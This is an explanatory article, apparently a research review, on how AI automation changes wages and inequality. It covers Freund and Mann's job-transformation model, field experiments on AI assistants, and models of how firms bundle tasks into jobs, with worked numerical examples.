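| B | $25 | $24 | Analysis |
| C | $18 | $22 | Sales |
| D | $12 | $20 | Sales |

The two analysts earn $27.50 an hour on average and the two salespeople $21, so analysis seems to pay $6.50 more. But if all four did analysis, they would average $21.25, slightly less than the $21.50 they would average in sales. Worker C would lose $4 an hour by switching from sales to analysis.

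Economists call this a Roy model, after a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy. In Autor and Handel's version, a task can pay differently in different occupations because workers cannot sell an hour of analysis separately from the rest of their job. If one occupation paid more for every task than another, everyone would choose it over the other. Occupations that pay unusually well for one task should therefore pay less for others. Autor and Handel reported strong support for this prediction in the 2009 version of their paper.

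To predict who gains from automation, a researcher needs to know what each worker would earn in every occupation, including what worker A would earn in sales. But wage surveys record only pay in the occupation each worker chose.

### How losing a task changes a worker's pay

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, try to estimate the missing numbers. Job transformation is a change in the mix of tasks that workers in an occupation perform. In one of their examples, from a 19th-century Massachusetts textile company, handloom weavers did 14 of 17 listed tasks. By 1883, power-loom weavers did only nine, two of them less often than before, and spent more of their time on work such as fixing broken threads.

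There are signs that AI is having a similar effect. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that American workers highly exposed to large language models have switched activities within their jobs more since the models were introduced, relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, conclude that generative AI rapidly changed how people do their jobs but had not affected their pay after two years.

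In Freund and Mann's model, an occupation's output is

Y = X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

where X₁ is the amount of the first task and α₁ is its weight. The weights add up to one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is also one, so each task accounts for a fixed share of spending, whatever it costs. Either a worker or a machine does each task. A worker produces most by dividing the day in proportion to the weights of the tasks that people do. If A₁ is the resulting share of working time for the first task, and s₁ is the logarithm of the worker's hourly output in it, the worker's log wage is

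w = μ + A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + ε

Here μ is the same for everyone in the occupation, and ε is a random fluctuation from year to year.

Now suppose a machine takes over a task that fills a share *a* of the working day. Let S be the worker's skill in that task and R the worker's average skill in the remaining tasks, weighted by time. Before automation, skill contributes aS + (1 − a)R to the log wage. Afterwards the remaining tasks fill the whole day in their old proportions, so skill contributes R. The difference is the job-transformation effect:

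a × (R − S)

Freund and Mann give an example with five tasks, the first of which a machine takes over.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time before | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of time after | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Suppose a worker is 0.5 log points better at task 1 than at the rest, and so produces about 65% more per hour at it. The effect on the worker's pay is 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10, a loss of about 10%. A colleague who is 0.5 log points worse at task 1 than at the rest gains 0.10 log points. Someone who is equally good at all the tasks neither gains nor loses from job transformation, whatever their skill level.

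Automation also changes μ, which reflects the loss of work to machines, the gain in productivity and any change in the price of the occupation's product. These effects are the same for every worker in the occupation, and they are the only effects in standard models of automation. If each job consisted of a single task, all the workers who stayed in an occupation would see the same change in pay.

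Machines may also take over only part of a task. If they do half of task 1, its share of the working day falls to 0.11 instead of zero. One worker then loses about 0.044 and the other gains about 0.044, compared with 0.10 each when machines do the whole task. This calculation assumes that each worker is equally good at both halves, so it cannot represent software that does the easy half and leaves the hard one, the case that matters most in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise.

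Skill in task 2 has no effect on pay in this occupation, but it affects which other jobs the worker could take. Freund and Mann add a second occupation in which tasks 1 to 5 have shares of 0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so automating task 1 does not change it. A hypothetical worker has a skill of −1 in task 1, 0.4 in task 5 and zero in the others. If μ is the same in both occupations and stays constant, this worker chooses the second occupation before automation, because skill contributes −0.08 to the log wage in the first and zero in the second. After automation, skill contributes 0.15 in the first, so the worker can switch and earn about 16% more.

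### Inferring skills from pay and changes of job

In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) explain their method with software engineers, who code, and economists, who code and write. Suppose that economists spend half their time on each task, and that someone with zero skill in both would earn the same wage in either occupation. A worker who earns 0.4 log points more than that zero-skill wage as an engineer, and 0.1 more as an economist, has a coding skill of 0.4 and a writing skill of −0.2, because the two skills must average 0.1.

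Occupational choices also provide information about the skills of workers who never change jobs. If someone has only ever worked as an economist and earns 0.1 more than the baseline, they would probably have earned less as an engineer, which suggests that their coding skill is below 0.1 and their writing skill is above it.

Freund and Mann apply this logic to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed a group of Americans since they were aged 14 to 22. They use 110,618 yearly observations of 6,033 workers, about 18 per worker, in 93 groups of occupations, up to 2018. They estimate the distribution of skills in the population, rather than each person's skills, by finding the distribution that makes the observed wages and choices most likely. With 38 types of task, this distribution has 38 averages, 38 standard deviations and 703 correlations.

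The method also requires knowing how people in each occupation divide their time among types of task. Freund and Mann had a language model list the skills needed for each of about 19,000 O\*NET tasks, then used a clustering algorithm to group tasks with similar requirements into the 38 types, such as "processing and analyzing records" and "providing customer service". They then had a language model write a time diary for each occupation, with instructions to make the shares add up to one. This avoids the excess hours that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got when they asked about durations, but does not ensure that the shares are accurate.

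To check the diaries, Freund and Mann had the model produce similar ones for a 2012 German survey in which workers reported how they divided their time among 17 tasks. The correlation between the diaries and the workers' reports was 0.54 for the average occupation, but it varied widely and was lowest for three groups of clerks. Freund and Mann attribute the clerks' low correlations mainly to an ambiguous survey item, since German respondents may have understood "programming" as using a computer. They may be right, but the evidence for the diaries is still weakest in office work, where exposure to language models is highest.

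Another check was to generate artificial workers from the estimated model and apply the method to them. It recovered the skill distribution well. This shows that the method works if the model is correct, but it cannot show whether the model is correct. Comparisons with real data are more informative about that:

| | Data or earlier studies | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log wages | 0.54 | 0.57 |
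| Share of wage variation that is between occupations | 30% | 13% |
| Correlation of analytical and social skills | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of analytical and manual skills | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Correlation of social and manual skills | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.34 |

The model gets the overall spread of wages about right, but it explains too little of why some occupations pay more than others. Its average wages for occupations correlate at only 0.49 with the actual averages. Freund and Mann say their skill correlations match earlier studies, though one of the three is just outside the range from those studies and another is at its edge.

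They also tested the model on the past. When they replaced the pre-2000 time shares with post-2000 ones, the model reproduced the rising reward for social skills that other researchers have documented, and the decline of middle-wage jobs. This is encouraging, but the test is not fully independent because the estimation had already used wages and occupational choices from both periods.

### Who gains and who loses

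For their projection, Freund and Mann use a separate set of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which measure automation rather than exposure in general. If the raters judged 40% of the O\*NET tasks in a cluster to be fully automatable, machines take over 40% of that cluster in the projection. Most of the affected work is information processing. They assume the machines are just productive enough for firms to adopt them in every occupation, so the projection leaves out the larger productivity gains that better machines would bring.

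Workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, and workers in highly exposed ones lose. This pattern disappears when Freund and Mann hold the mix of tasks constant. It arises because people choose occupations for the tasks that fill most of the day. If a task takes up 10% of the time, few workers chose the job because of it, and they may be 0.3 log points worse at it than at their other tasks. Losing it then raises their pay by 0.03 log points. If a task takes up half the time, many workers chose the job because they are good at it. If they are 0.3 log points better at it than at their other tasks, losing it lowers their pay by 0.15 log points.

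These averages hide large differences between people in the same occupation. Workers who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Those who gain had chosen the job for reasons other than the automated tasks. Freund and Mann describe those who lose as "trapped", because the other occupations they would likely choose use similar skills and now pay less too. Workers who move into highly exposed occupations tend to gain, like the worker in the two-occupation example.

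The finding about stayers is not robust. In the 2025 version, workers who stayed in highly exposed occupations mostly gained, and those who left suffered the large losses. Leavers still lose most in a supplementary slide from June 2026, which contradicts the main presentation. Unlike the newer scenario, the 2025 scenario fully automated a single type of task, processing and analysing records, and held the prices of occupations' products constant. The finding probably changed because the newer scenario automates parts of many related tasks at once, which leaves specialists with fewer good alternatives.

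The 2025 version also shows that average wages by occupation can make exposure to automation look good for pay even when the exposed workers lose. After record processing was automated, average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who had worked in those occupations beforehand lost on average. Many specialists in records had left and been replaced by people who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work.

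Freund and Mann expect this problem to be worse for AI than it was for industrial robots. They estimate that people differ much more in their ability to process information than in their ability to do physical labour. When everyone is about equally good at a task, R − S varies less between workers, and so do the effects of losing the task. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, suggests that people differ more in their ability to process information partly because it usually takes years of education or experience to do well.

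Across all occupations, the reward for analytical skills falls in the 2026 projection, while the rewards for social and nonroutine manual skills rise. Analytical skills are more common among high earners, so low earners gain slightly more on average. Without job transformation, the rewards for skills hardly change and the advantage for low earners disappears.

However, a fall in the reward for analytical skills only weakly predicts whether a technology favours low earners. Freund and Mann also simulated the automation of other types of task. Across these simulations, the change in the reward for analytical skills had a correlation of only −0.24 with how much the bottom fifth of earners gained relative to the top fifth.

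A larger average gain for low earners also doesn't guarantee that inequality falls. At every point in the initial wage distribution, the average change is within about 3% of zero, while individual changes are much larger. Suppose log wages have a standard deviation of 0.57, as in the model, and the average gain falls by one percentage point for each standard deviation increase in initial log wage. If individual changes vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard deviation of log wages rises from 0.57 to 0.58, because this variation adds more inequality than the larger average gains for low earners remove.

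### How reliable are the inferred skills?

The method treats any persistent difference in pay that occupation does not explain as a difference in skill. The model does not account separately for age or gender, so if an employer pays women less for the same work, the women appear less skilled. It also ignores the order in which people hold their jobs. Someone who earned little as a clerk at 25 and a lot as a manager at 45 appears to have always been better at managing, although 20 years of experience may explain the difference.

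Freund and Mann assume that skills never change, so they apply their 2025 results to only the first three to five years after automation. Over a longer period, workers who spend more time on the remaining tasks should get better at them, which would reduce the losses. Freund told McKay that people who chose their jobs partly because they are good at learning may not find it so hard to change jobs. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) assume that workers build skills on the job. They infer skills from panel data combined with a database of what each task requires.

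The model also leaves out the costs of changing occupation, such as retraining or getting a licence. In the 2025 version, only 18% of workers stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the data. Workers in the 2026 version still change occupation too often. Freund and Mann acknowledge that leaving out these costs can make people seem too specialised. If a nurse remains a nurse because retraining is expensive, the estimates may wrongly imply that the nurse would be bad at other work. Overestimating specialisation makes R − S too large, for losers as well as winners.

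Errors in the data could bias the results in either direction. In the survey, about 37% of workers appear to change occupation each year, even though all jobs are sorted into just 93 groups. Some of these changes are probably coding errors, each of which makes a worker appear to have tried a different set of tasks.

Freund and Mann prove that wages and choices would reveal the skill distribution if each worker were observed infinitely many times in every occupation, the time shares were accurate, and occupations differed enough in their mixes of tasks. With 18 observations per worker, much of the missing information has to come from the assumption that skills follow a normal distribution. That assumption determines, for example, the estimated number of excellent analysts who are also excellent negotiators, even if few people in the survey did both kinds of work. If such combinations are more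 common than a normal distribution implies, more specialists have another strong skill to use when their main task is automated.

The age of the sample is a smaller concern. Its youngest members were in their fifties by 2018 and chose their first occupations before most offices had computers. However, Freund and Mann obtained very similar estimates in 2025 from a later survey of people who were young in 1997. Neither survey covers people entering the labour market now.

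A more serious problem for the projected losses is that the model assumes firms automate the same fraction of a task in every occupation and for every worker. In the 2025 version, firms decide what to automate before they know which occupation or worker they will have. A real law firm might keep an exceptional document reviewer on the most difficult files and use software for the files other reviewers would have handled. Workers who are better than the machine would then keep some of the task and lose less. These workers have the most to lose in the model, so assuming uniform automation probably exaggerates the worst outcomes.

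Setting the elasticity between tasks to one matters less for comparisons between workers. The table uses the constant-elasticity formula to compare two workers in the five-task example with a colleague who is equally good at every task. The two workers are equally good at tasks 3 to 5, but one is 0.5 log points better at task 1 and the other is 0.5 log points worse.

| Elasticity between tasks | Effect on the worker who is worse at task 1 | Effect on the worker who is better at task 1 |
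|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Specialists in the automated task lose relative to their colleagues in every row, so this prediction does not depend on the elasticity. The elasticity matters more for estimating skills. At an elasticity of one, everyone in an occupation divides the day the same way, regardless of skill. But Autor and Handel found that workers in the same occupation report different tasks. If good negotiators spend more of their time negotiating, using the occupation's average time shares gives the wrong estimates of their skills. Correcting this would require a survey that records each worker's tasks and pay and follows them across occupations.

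## Can experiments in one job predict what happens to inequality?

Researchers can use an experiment to measure how a tool changes workers' output without estimating their whole skill portfolios. They usually give an AI tool to some of the people doing a job and compare them with others who don't have it. They divide both groups into weaker and stronger performers based on earlier output, then check which performers gain more from the tool. If the weaker performers gain more, the tool has narrowed the performance gap, and many readers take this as a sign that AI will reduce inequality.

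The October 2025 version of *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, by Benzell and Myers, collects ten studies with mixed results. The gap narrowed in seven studies, which covered writing, creative work, law, programming, customer support, consulting and taxi driving. It widened in the other three, on debating, investment decisions and running a small business.

### A narrower gap in a call centre, a wider one in Kenya

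*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times, and compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. In the paper's 2023 version, the gain for novices and low-skilled agents was 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

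The Kenyan experiment had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant questions on WhatsApp, and the other half received ordinary training guides. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

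Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, attributes this to weaker owners asking about harder problems. The published paper instead attributes it to the advice they chose to follow, not to differences in their questions or in the assistant's answers. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker owners more often followed generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the underlying problem.

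A newer experiment compares people who would rarely work in the same job. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, argue that studies within firms understate differences in education because firms hire similar people for the same work. They asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to a fictional boss, with or without a GPT-4.1 assistant. The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83, narrowing the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14. In follow-up questions without AI, the gap among those who had used the assistant was still only 0.20. But these questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they are weak evidence of lasting skill.

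### When the tool overtakes one worker and then the other

Benzell and Myers's model can produce both kinds of result. Each job has two tasks, and each worker has a skill level in each. A worker uses the tool for a task only if the tool is better at it. In the simplest version, output is the square root of the product of the two skill levels, so the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is one. Delegating a task does not free time for the other one, so the model leaves out the focus mechanism in *O-Ring Automation*.

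Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 3 in task one and 6 in task two, and a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. The tool can do only task one. The last two columns of the table use the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights on the tasks.

| Tool's level in task one | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio | Ratio at elasticity 0.5 | Ratio at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
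| No tool | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 3.46 | 2.54 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| 12 | 8.49 | 4.90 | 3.59 | 1.73 | 2.33 | 1.47 |

Until the tool reaches level 3, only the weak worker uses it, and the gap narrows. Above that level both workers use it, and they differ only in task two, where the strong worker is three times as good. Each improvement in the tool then adds more to the strong worker's output than to the weak worker's, so the gap widens again. It exceeds its original size once the tool passes about level 7.5.

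An experiment with a tool at level 3 would correctly find a narrower gap, but it would be a poor guide to a better tool's effect. AI models improve quickly: the Kenyan and Argentine assistants ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and much stronger models have come out since.

Researchers could test the prediction by varying the capability of the AI model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 managers, data analysts and consultants to work without AI or with one of thirteen language models of differing capability. Comparing weaker and stronger professionals across the thirteen models would show whether the gap between them narrows and then widens as the models become more capable. The gains in that trial also differed by type of task, so a model may be better than most workers at one part of a job and worse at another.

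### Levels or ratios?

When the elasticity is one, the gap later widens only if it is measured as the difference between the strong and weak workers' outputs. The ratio of their outputs falls from 3 to 1.73 and stays there, because once both use the tool, each improvement raises their output by the same percentage. Benzell and Myers mention measures that divide the gap by total output, such as the Gini coefficient, but prefer the difference because they always compare the same workers. The Gini coefficient here falls from 0.25 to 0.13 and doesn't rise again.

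Research on wage inequality usually compares wages using ratios or logarithms, as do most of the models in earlier sections. If pay followed output in this example, those measures would show a lasting fall in inequality, while the difference in dollars would fall and then rise. Both results would be correct, because ratios and logarithms measure relative differences in pay and the dollar gap measures the absolute difference.

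The ratio can rise again if the tasks are stronger complements. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it climbs from 1.67 towards 3 as the tool improves, because output depends increasingly on task two. At an elasticity of 2, it keeps falling towards 1, even though the difference in output eventually grows. Whether better tools widen proportional gaps therefore depends on this elasticity, and there is little evidence on its size.

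The ratio never exceeds its starting value of 3 in these cases, because the strong worker is three times as good at both tasks. A tool can make the proportional gap wider than it was without AI only if the stronger worker's advantage is larger in the task that the tool cannot do.

The choice of measure also affects how to interpret real experiments. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of management consultants in which AI improved the weaker half's performance by 43% and the stronger half's by 17%. The ratio between the halves therefore fell. The difference fell too, unless the stronger half had initially performed more than 2.5 times as well, which is unlikely among consultants at one firm but quite possible in jobs where the best people produce several times as much as the worst. Results in standard deviations or points, like those from Argentina, measure differences, not ratios. Scales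 with a maximum add another problem, because people already near the top have little room to gain.

### Are the same people good at both tasks?

In the example so far, the stronger worker is better at both tasks. If instead one worker has skills of 3 and 1 in the two tasks and the other has skills of 1 and 2, their outputs are 1.73 and 1.41, a ratio of 1.22. A tool that does task two at level 2 helps only the stronger worker and raises the ratio to 1.73. A tool that does task one at level 2.25 helps only the weaker worker, whose output rises to 2.12. The ratio of the higher output to the lower is again 1.22, but the worker who produced less now produces more. Measuring only the spread of output would not reveal this switch, which is why Benzell and Myers stress the need to follow individual workers.

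The model's predictions therefore depend on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Among broad types of skill, social skills are positively correlated with analytical skills but negatively correlated with manual ones in the studies that Freund and Mann used to check their estimates. For narrower skills, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 American workers who had taken the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation was about 0.3 to 0.5 in legal services and the information sector, and close to 0.8 in food preparation and cleaning. No industry or occupation had a negative correlation.

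These figures might explain why most experiments found that gaps between workers narrowed. The tools were mainly for cognitive work, in which skills seem to go together, and they outperformed the weakest workers but not the strongest. However, the figures compare mathematics with verbal reasoning, which are not two tasks within a job. A support agent has to diagnose a fault and calm an angry customer, and test scores are weak evidence of whether the same agents are good at both. The sample also leaves out everyone who never took the test.

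Sorting into firms can even reverse the sign of the correlation between workers' skills at two tasks. In Benzell and Myers's extension of Kremer's O-ring model, high-output workers end up at the same firms. Suppose two workers have skills of (3, 6) and (6, 3), and two others have (1, 2) and (2, 1). The correlation between the skills is 0.29 across all four workers. If the first two work at one firm and the others at another, the correlation within each firm is −1, because colleagues with the same output can differ only by being better at one task and worse at the other.

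If skills follow a log-normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ for the logarithm of each skill and a correlation c between the two logarithms in the population, the correlation within a firm is

−exp(−σ²(1 − c)/2)

This is always negative. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.61, it is about −0.95.

This result cannot hold exactly, because real firms have both weaker and stronger performers for experimenters to study. Sorting must therefore be incomplete, and the correlation among colleagues could have either sign. Still, sorting is a reason why an experiment in one company may not predict what happens across an occupation. Even a firm that hires on overall ability lowers the correlation, because it accepts applicants who are poor at one task only if they are good at the other.

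### Workers who do worse with the tool

A worker in the model can always ignore the tool, so access to it never lowers anyone's output. The results for the weaker Kenyan business owners contradict this, as do those for the best agents in an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer-service agents in their first year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them saw AI suggestions that they could send, edit or ignore. Access raised customer ratings (out of five) by 0.81 points for the 20% of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the 20% with the highest.

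Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the suggestions seem to have spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. Always using the tool, compared with never using it, increased an agent's time away from a chat by an estimated 27%, but this estimate is only weakly significant.

The gains of the weakest agents may be partly due to chance. Agents with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to get better ones the next, with or without AI, and the average agent received only about 33 ratings a month. Among agents with the tool, the bottom fifth's average rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81. This implies that similar agents without the tool hardly improved, which would be surprising, so the estimate is probably too high.

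Benzell and Myers suggest treating skill in using AI as a further task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants study a technical subject with or without a language model. The best predictor of who gained was how well participants could get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them. Those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. If this skill is unrelated to other skills, AI may change who the top performers are more than it changes the gap between top and bottom performers.

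A university debating competition shows how hard it is to separate skill in using AI from skill in the remaining tasks. In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) held a first round without ChatGPT, then randomly allowed half of the 142 students to prepare with it. Judges who knew nothing of the experiment scored recordings of the debates. Among students in the top half after the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 5.2% higher than those without. In the bottom half, ChatGPT made no difference. Roldán-Monés argues that stronger students were better at extracting and using information. But students still had to deliver their own speeches, so poor delivery may also have kept weaker students from benefiting from better arguments. Depending on which explanation is right, weaker students might need training in using AI or in debating.

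The type of tool may also matter. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that experienced programmers accept AI agents' suggestions more often than inexperienced programmers do, but that the reverse is true for tools that complete a line of code.

### What experiments hold fixed

Experiments usually assign access to a tool at random, but at work people often decide for themselves whether to use it. Imas cites Danish data in which workers who took up ChatGPT already earned more before it existed, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it at work. At Alibaba, where the suggestions appeared next to every chat, the weakest fifth of agents used them in 39% of chats and the strongest fifth in 18%. So who benefits may depend on whether the employer builds the tool into the job or leaves workers to find it.

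Experiments also hold employment fixed. Suppose a firm has ten novices who each resolve two issues an hour and ten experts who each resolve four. AI raises the novices' output by 30% and the experts' by 5%, so the ratio of expert to novice output falls from 2 to about 1.6. Together they can now resolve 68 issues an hour instead of 60. If customers still bring only 60, the firm can dismiss three novices. If it does, the performance gap among the remaining workers is narrower than before AI, but three of the novices AI was supposed to help lose their jobs.

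Employers may also hire fewer beginners. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms, who were less willing to use AI instead of an additional entry-level employee when the tasks were more complex. Managers expected to hire fewer beginners and fewer experienced workers, although hiring shifted towards experienced workers in relative terms. The researchers had expected AI to increase demand for experienced workers. The survey measured stated intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a vacancy to fill.

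Most experiments measure output, not pay. A support agent on an hourly wage who resolves a third more issues may earn nothing extra. If the tool lets many more people do the job well, the wage may fall for everyone in it, as in Autor and Thompson's model. The Kenyan study measured revenues and profits, which are closer to income, and the gap widened in both.

These experiments don't measure gaps between occupations. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that AI could raise productivity in well-paid office work and do little for low-paid services. Suppose two analysts earn $40 and $60 an hour and a cleaner earns $15. If AI raises the analysts' pay to $56 and $70, the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.25, but their average pay rises from 3.3 to 4.2 times the cleaner's. Easier entry into analysts' jobs or other adjustments in wages and prices could offset this increase.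 Bessen and colleagues argue that pay gaps between firms can also widen when only some firms automate, because returns to skill rise in the remaining tasks and skilled workers move to the firms that pay more.

Finally, participants in an experiment do the same tasks whatever their strengths. Lichtinger notes that a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients, so giving both the same memo cannot show what happens when AI takes over most of the junior's work. Firms can also reassign tasks. If one worker is better at task one and another at task two, an employer may gain by letting each specialise. A tool that does task one well then removes much of the reason for employing the first worker.

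## What if firms redraw the boundaries of jobs?

In most of the models so far, a machine takes over some of a job's tasks and the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones. An employer could instead give the remaining tasks to someone else, or add tasks from another job. The choice depends largely on why one person did all the original tasks.

### Why one person does several tasks

The standard account of the trade-off is Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1992 article *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. According to the summary in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), firms must balance the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating workers whose tasks depend on one another. Suppose a team of n people splits the tasks evenly, and each person produces 100 × n^0.2 units but loses 8 units for every colleague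 they coordinate with. Output per person is 100 when people work alone, 107 in teams of two, 109 in teams of three and 108 in teams of four. The firm therefore divides the work among three people, even though a finer division would make each worker more skilled.

Coordination is expensive partly because employers often can't predict which tasks a customer will need. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a routine customer-service call that uncovers a much harder problem. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm told one of Garicano's co-authors that constantly switching between AI and human agents would cost too much.

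Doing one task can also make a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day coding and half debugging. If AI writes the code and debugging takes no longer than before, the programmer saves half the day. If debugging takes 60% longer because the code is unfamiliar, the programmer saves only a fifth of the day, and if it takes twice as long, the programmer saves no time.

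Responsibility is another reason not to split work. When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients and regulators may find it hard to tell who caused a mistake, so they prefer one person to answer for the whole. Splitting work also creates more mundane practical problems. AuntMinnieEurope's *An ugly new word for today's clinical radiologists* points out that if someone else inserts the needle for a contrast injection, the hospital has to train that person and take them away from other work, while the radiologist soon loses the skill.

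### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone while a person does the other. The paper calls the two tasks a weak bundle if separating them is cheap and a strong bundle if it is expensive.

Suppose a service consists of an hour of task A and an hour of task B, and workers earn $30 an hour. Without AI, the service costs $60. AI costs $2 per service and can either halve the worker's time on task A or do task A alone. If AI assists the worker, the service costs $47. If AI does task A alone, the service costs $32 plus the cost of separating the tasks, so the firm separates them only if that cost is below $15. The table applies when the price equals the cost and the wage stays the same.

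| | Weak bundle (separation costs $3) | Strong bundle (separation costs $25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest arrangement | AI does task A alone | AI assists with task A |
| Worker's time per service | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Price | $35 | $47 |
| Worker's share of revenue | 86% | 96% |
| Change in hours worked if demand elasticity is 0.5 | −35% | −15% |
| Change in hours worked if demand elasticity is 2 | +47% | +22% |

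A strong bundle protects employment when demand is inelastic, but when demand is elastic, the weak bundle gains more work because its price falls further. This fits Garicano and colleagues' finding that AI displaces workers from weak bundles only once demand is sufficiently inelastic. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* treats the finding as a prediction about timing, in which weakly bundled jobs decline only after demand becomes that inelastic.

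A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but it doesn't guarantee work for as many people. If the assistant cut the time for task A by 90%, each service would need 1.1 hours of a worker's time, hardly more than in the weak bundle.

Bundling also affects how much the owner of the AI can charge. In the weak bundle, a monopoly supplier could charge up to $27 per service before the firm went back to the old method, leaving the worker with half of the $60 price. In the strong bundle, it could charge up to $15, leaving the worker with three quarters.

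The bundle can weaken even if AI gets no better at either task. If the cost of separating the tasks falls from $16 to $14, the firm separates them, and the worker's time per service drops from 1.5 hours to one. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, describes unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation. More people can do the narrow jobs that remain, which pushes pay down.

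At travel agencies, by contrast, average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, even though employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Silicon Continent reports these figures, and Garicano attributes the rise in pay to online booking, which took over the weak part of the job and left agents with the strong part, such as planning elaborate trips. The average could also have risen because the lowest-paid agents left.

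A proper test of whether strong bundles protect jobs needs a measure of separation costs that does not depend on employment. Otherwise, a bundle might be called strong only because the job survived. Ercole (2026) took a step toward such a measure in *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?* by having a language model score the coordination costs of health-care tasks in O\*NET. Clinicians' jobs scored substantially higher than other health-care jobs, but it is still unknown whether the scores predict which jobs survive. Markus' Academy also reports a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

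### Where one job ends and the next begins

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) considers how firms divide a range of tasks, ordered by the expertise they require, into jobs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so having an expert also do easy tasks is an expensive way to get them done. But if the firm gives the easy tasks to someone else, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what the other person did. Firms set job boundaries to balance the expense of having experts do easy tasks against the effort of reconstructing work.

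A simple example shows how automation moves the boundaries. Suppose a unit of output takes an hour of tasks, ranked from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and someone who can do tasks up to level x earns 20 + 60x dollars an hour. Passing work from one person to another costs $8. If one person does everything, the unit costs $80. If a junior does the tasks up to level b and a senior does the rest, it costs

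b(20 + 60b) + 80(1 − b) + 8

This is lowest at b = 0.5, where it is $73. The table compares this starting point with three changes, assuming the machine costs almost nothing.

| Situation | Cheapest arrangement | Cost per unit | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Two jobs, boundary at 0.5 | $73.00 | $50 and $80 |
| Machine does 0.2 hours of the junior's work | Two jobs, boundary at 0.6 | $62.40 | $56 and $80 |
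| Machine does 0.4 hours of the junior's work | One job | $48.00 | $80 |
| No machine, but passing on work costs $3 | Three jobs | $66.00 | $40, $60 and $80 |

In the second row, the machine needs an operator who knows the context of the junior's work, so the junior keeps responsibility for those tasks. The firm now pays for fewer junior hours, which makes a more expert junior cheaper to hire, so it moves some of the senior's tasks into the junior job. Gans finds that this kind of automation widens jobs below the top one, as long as the number of jobs stays the same. The junior wage rises because the job's hardest task is now harder. The senior job loses a fifth of its tasks, but its wage does not change because its hardest task is the same.

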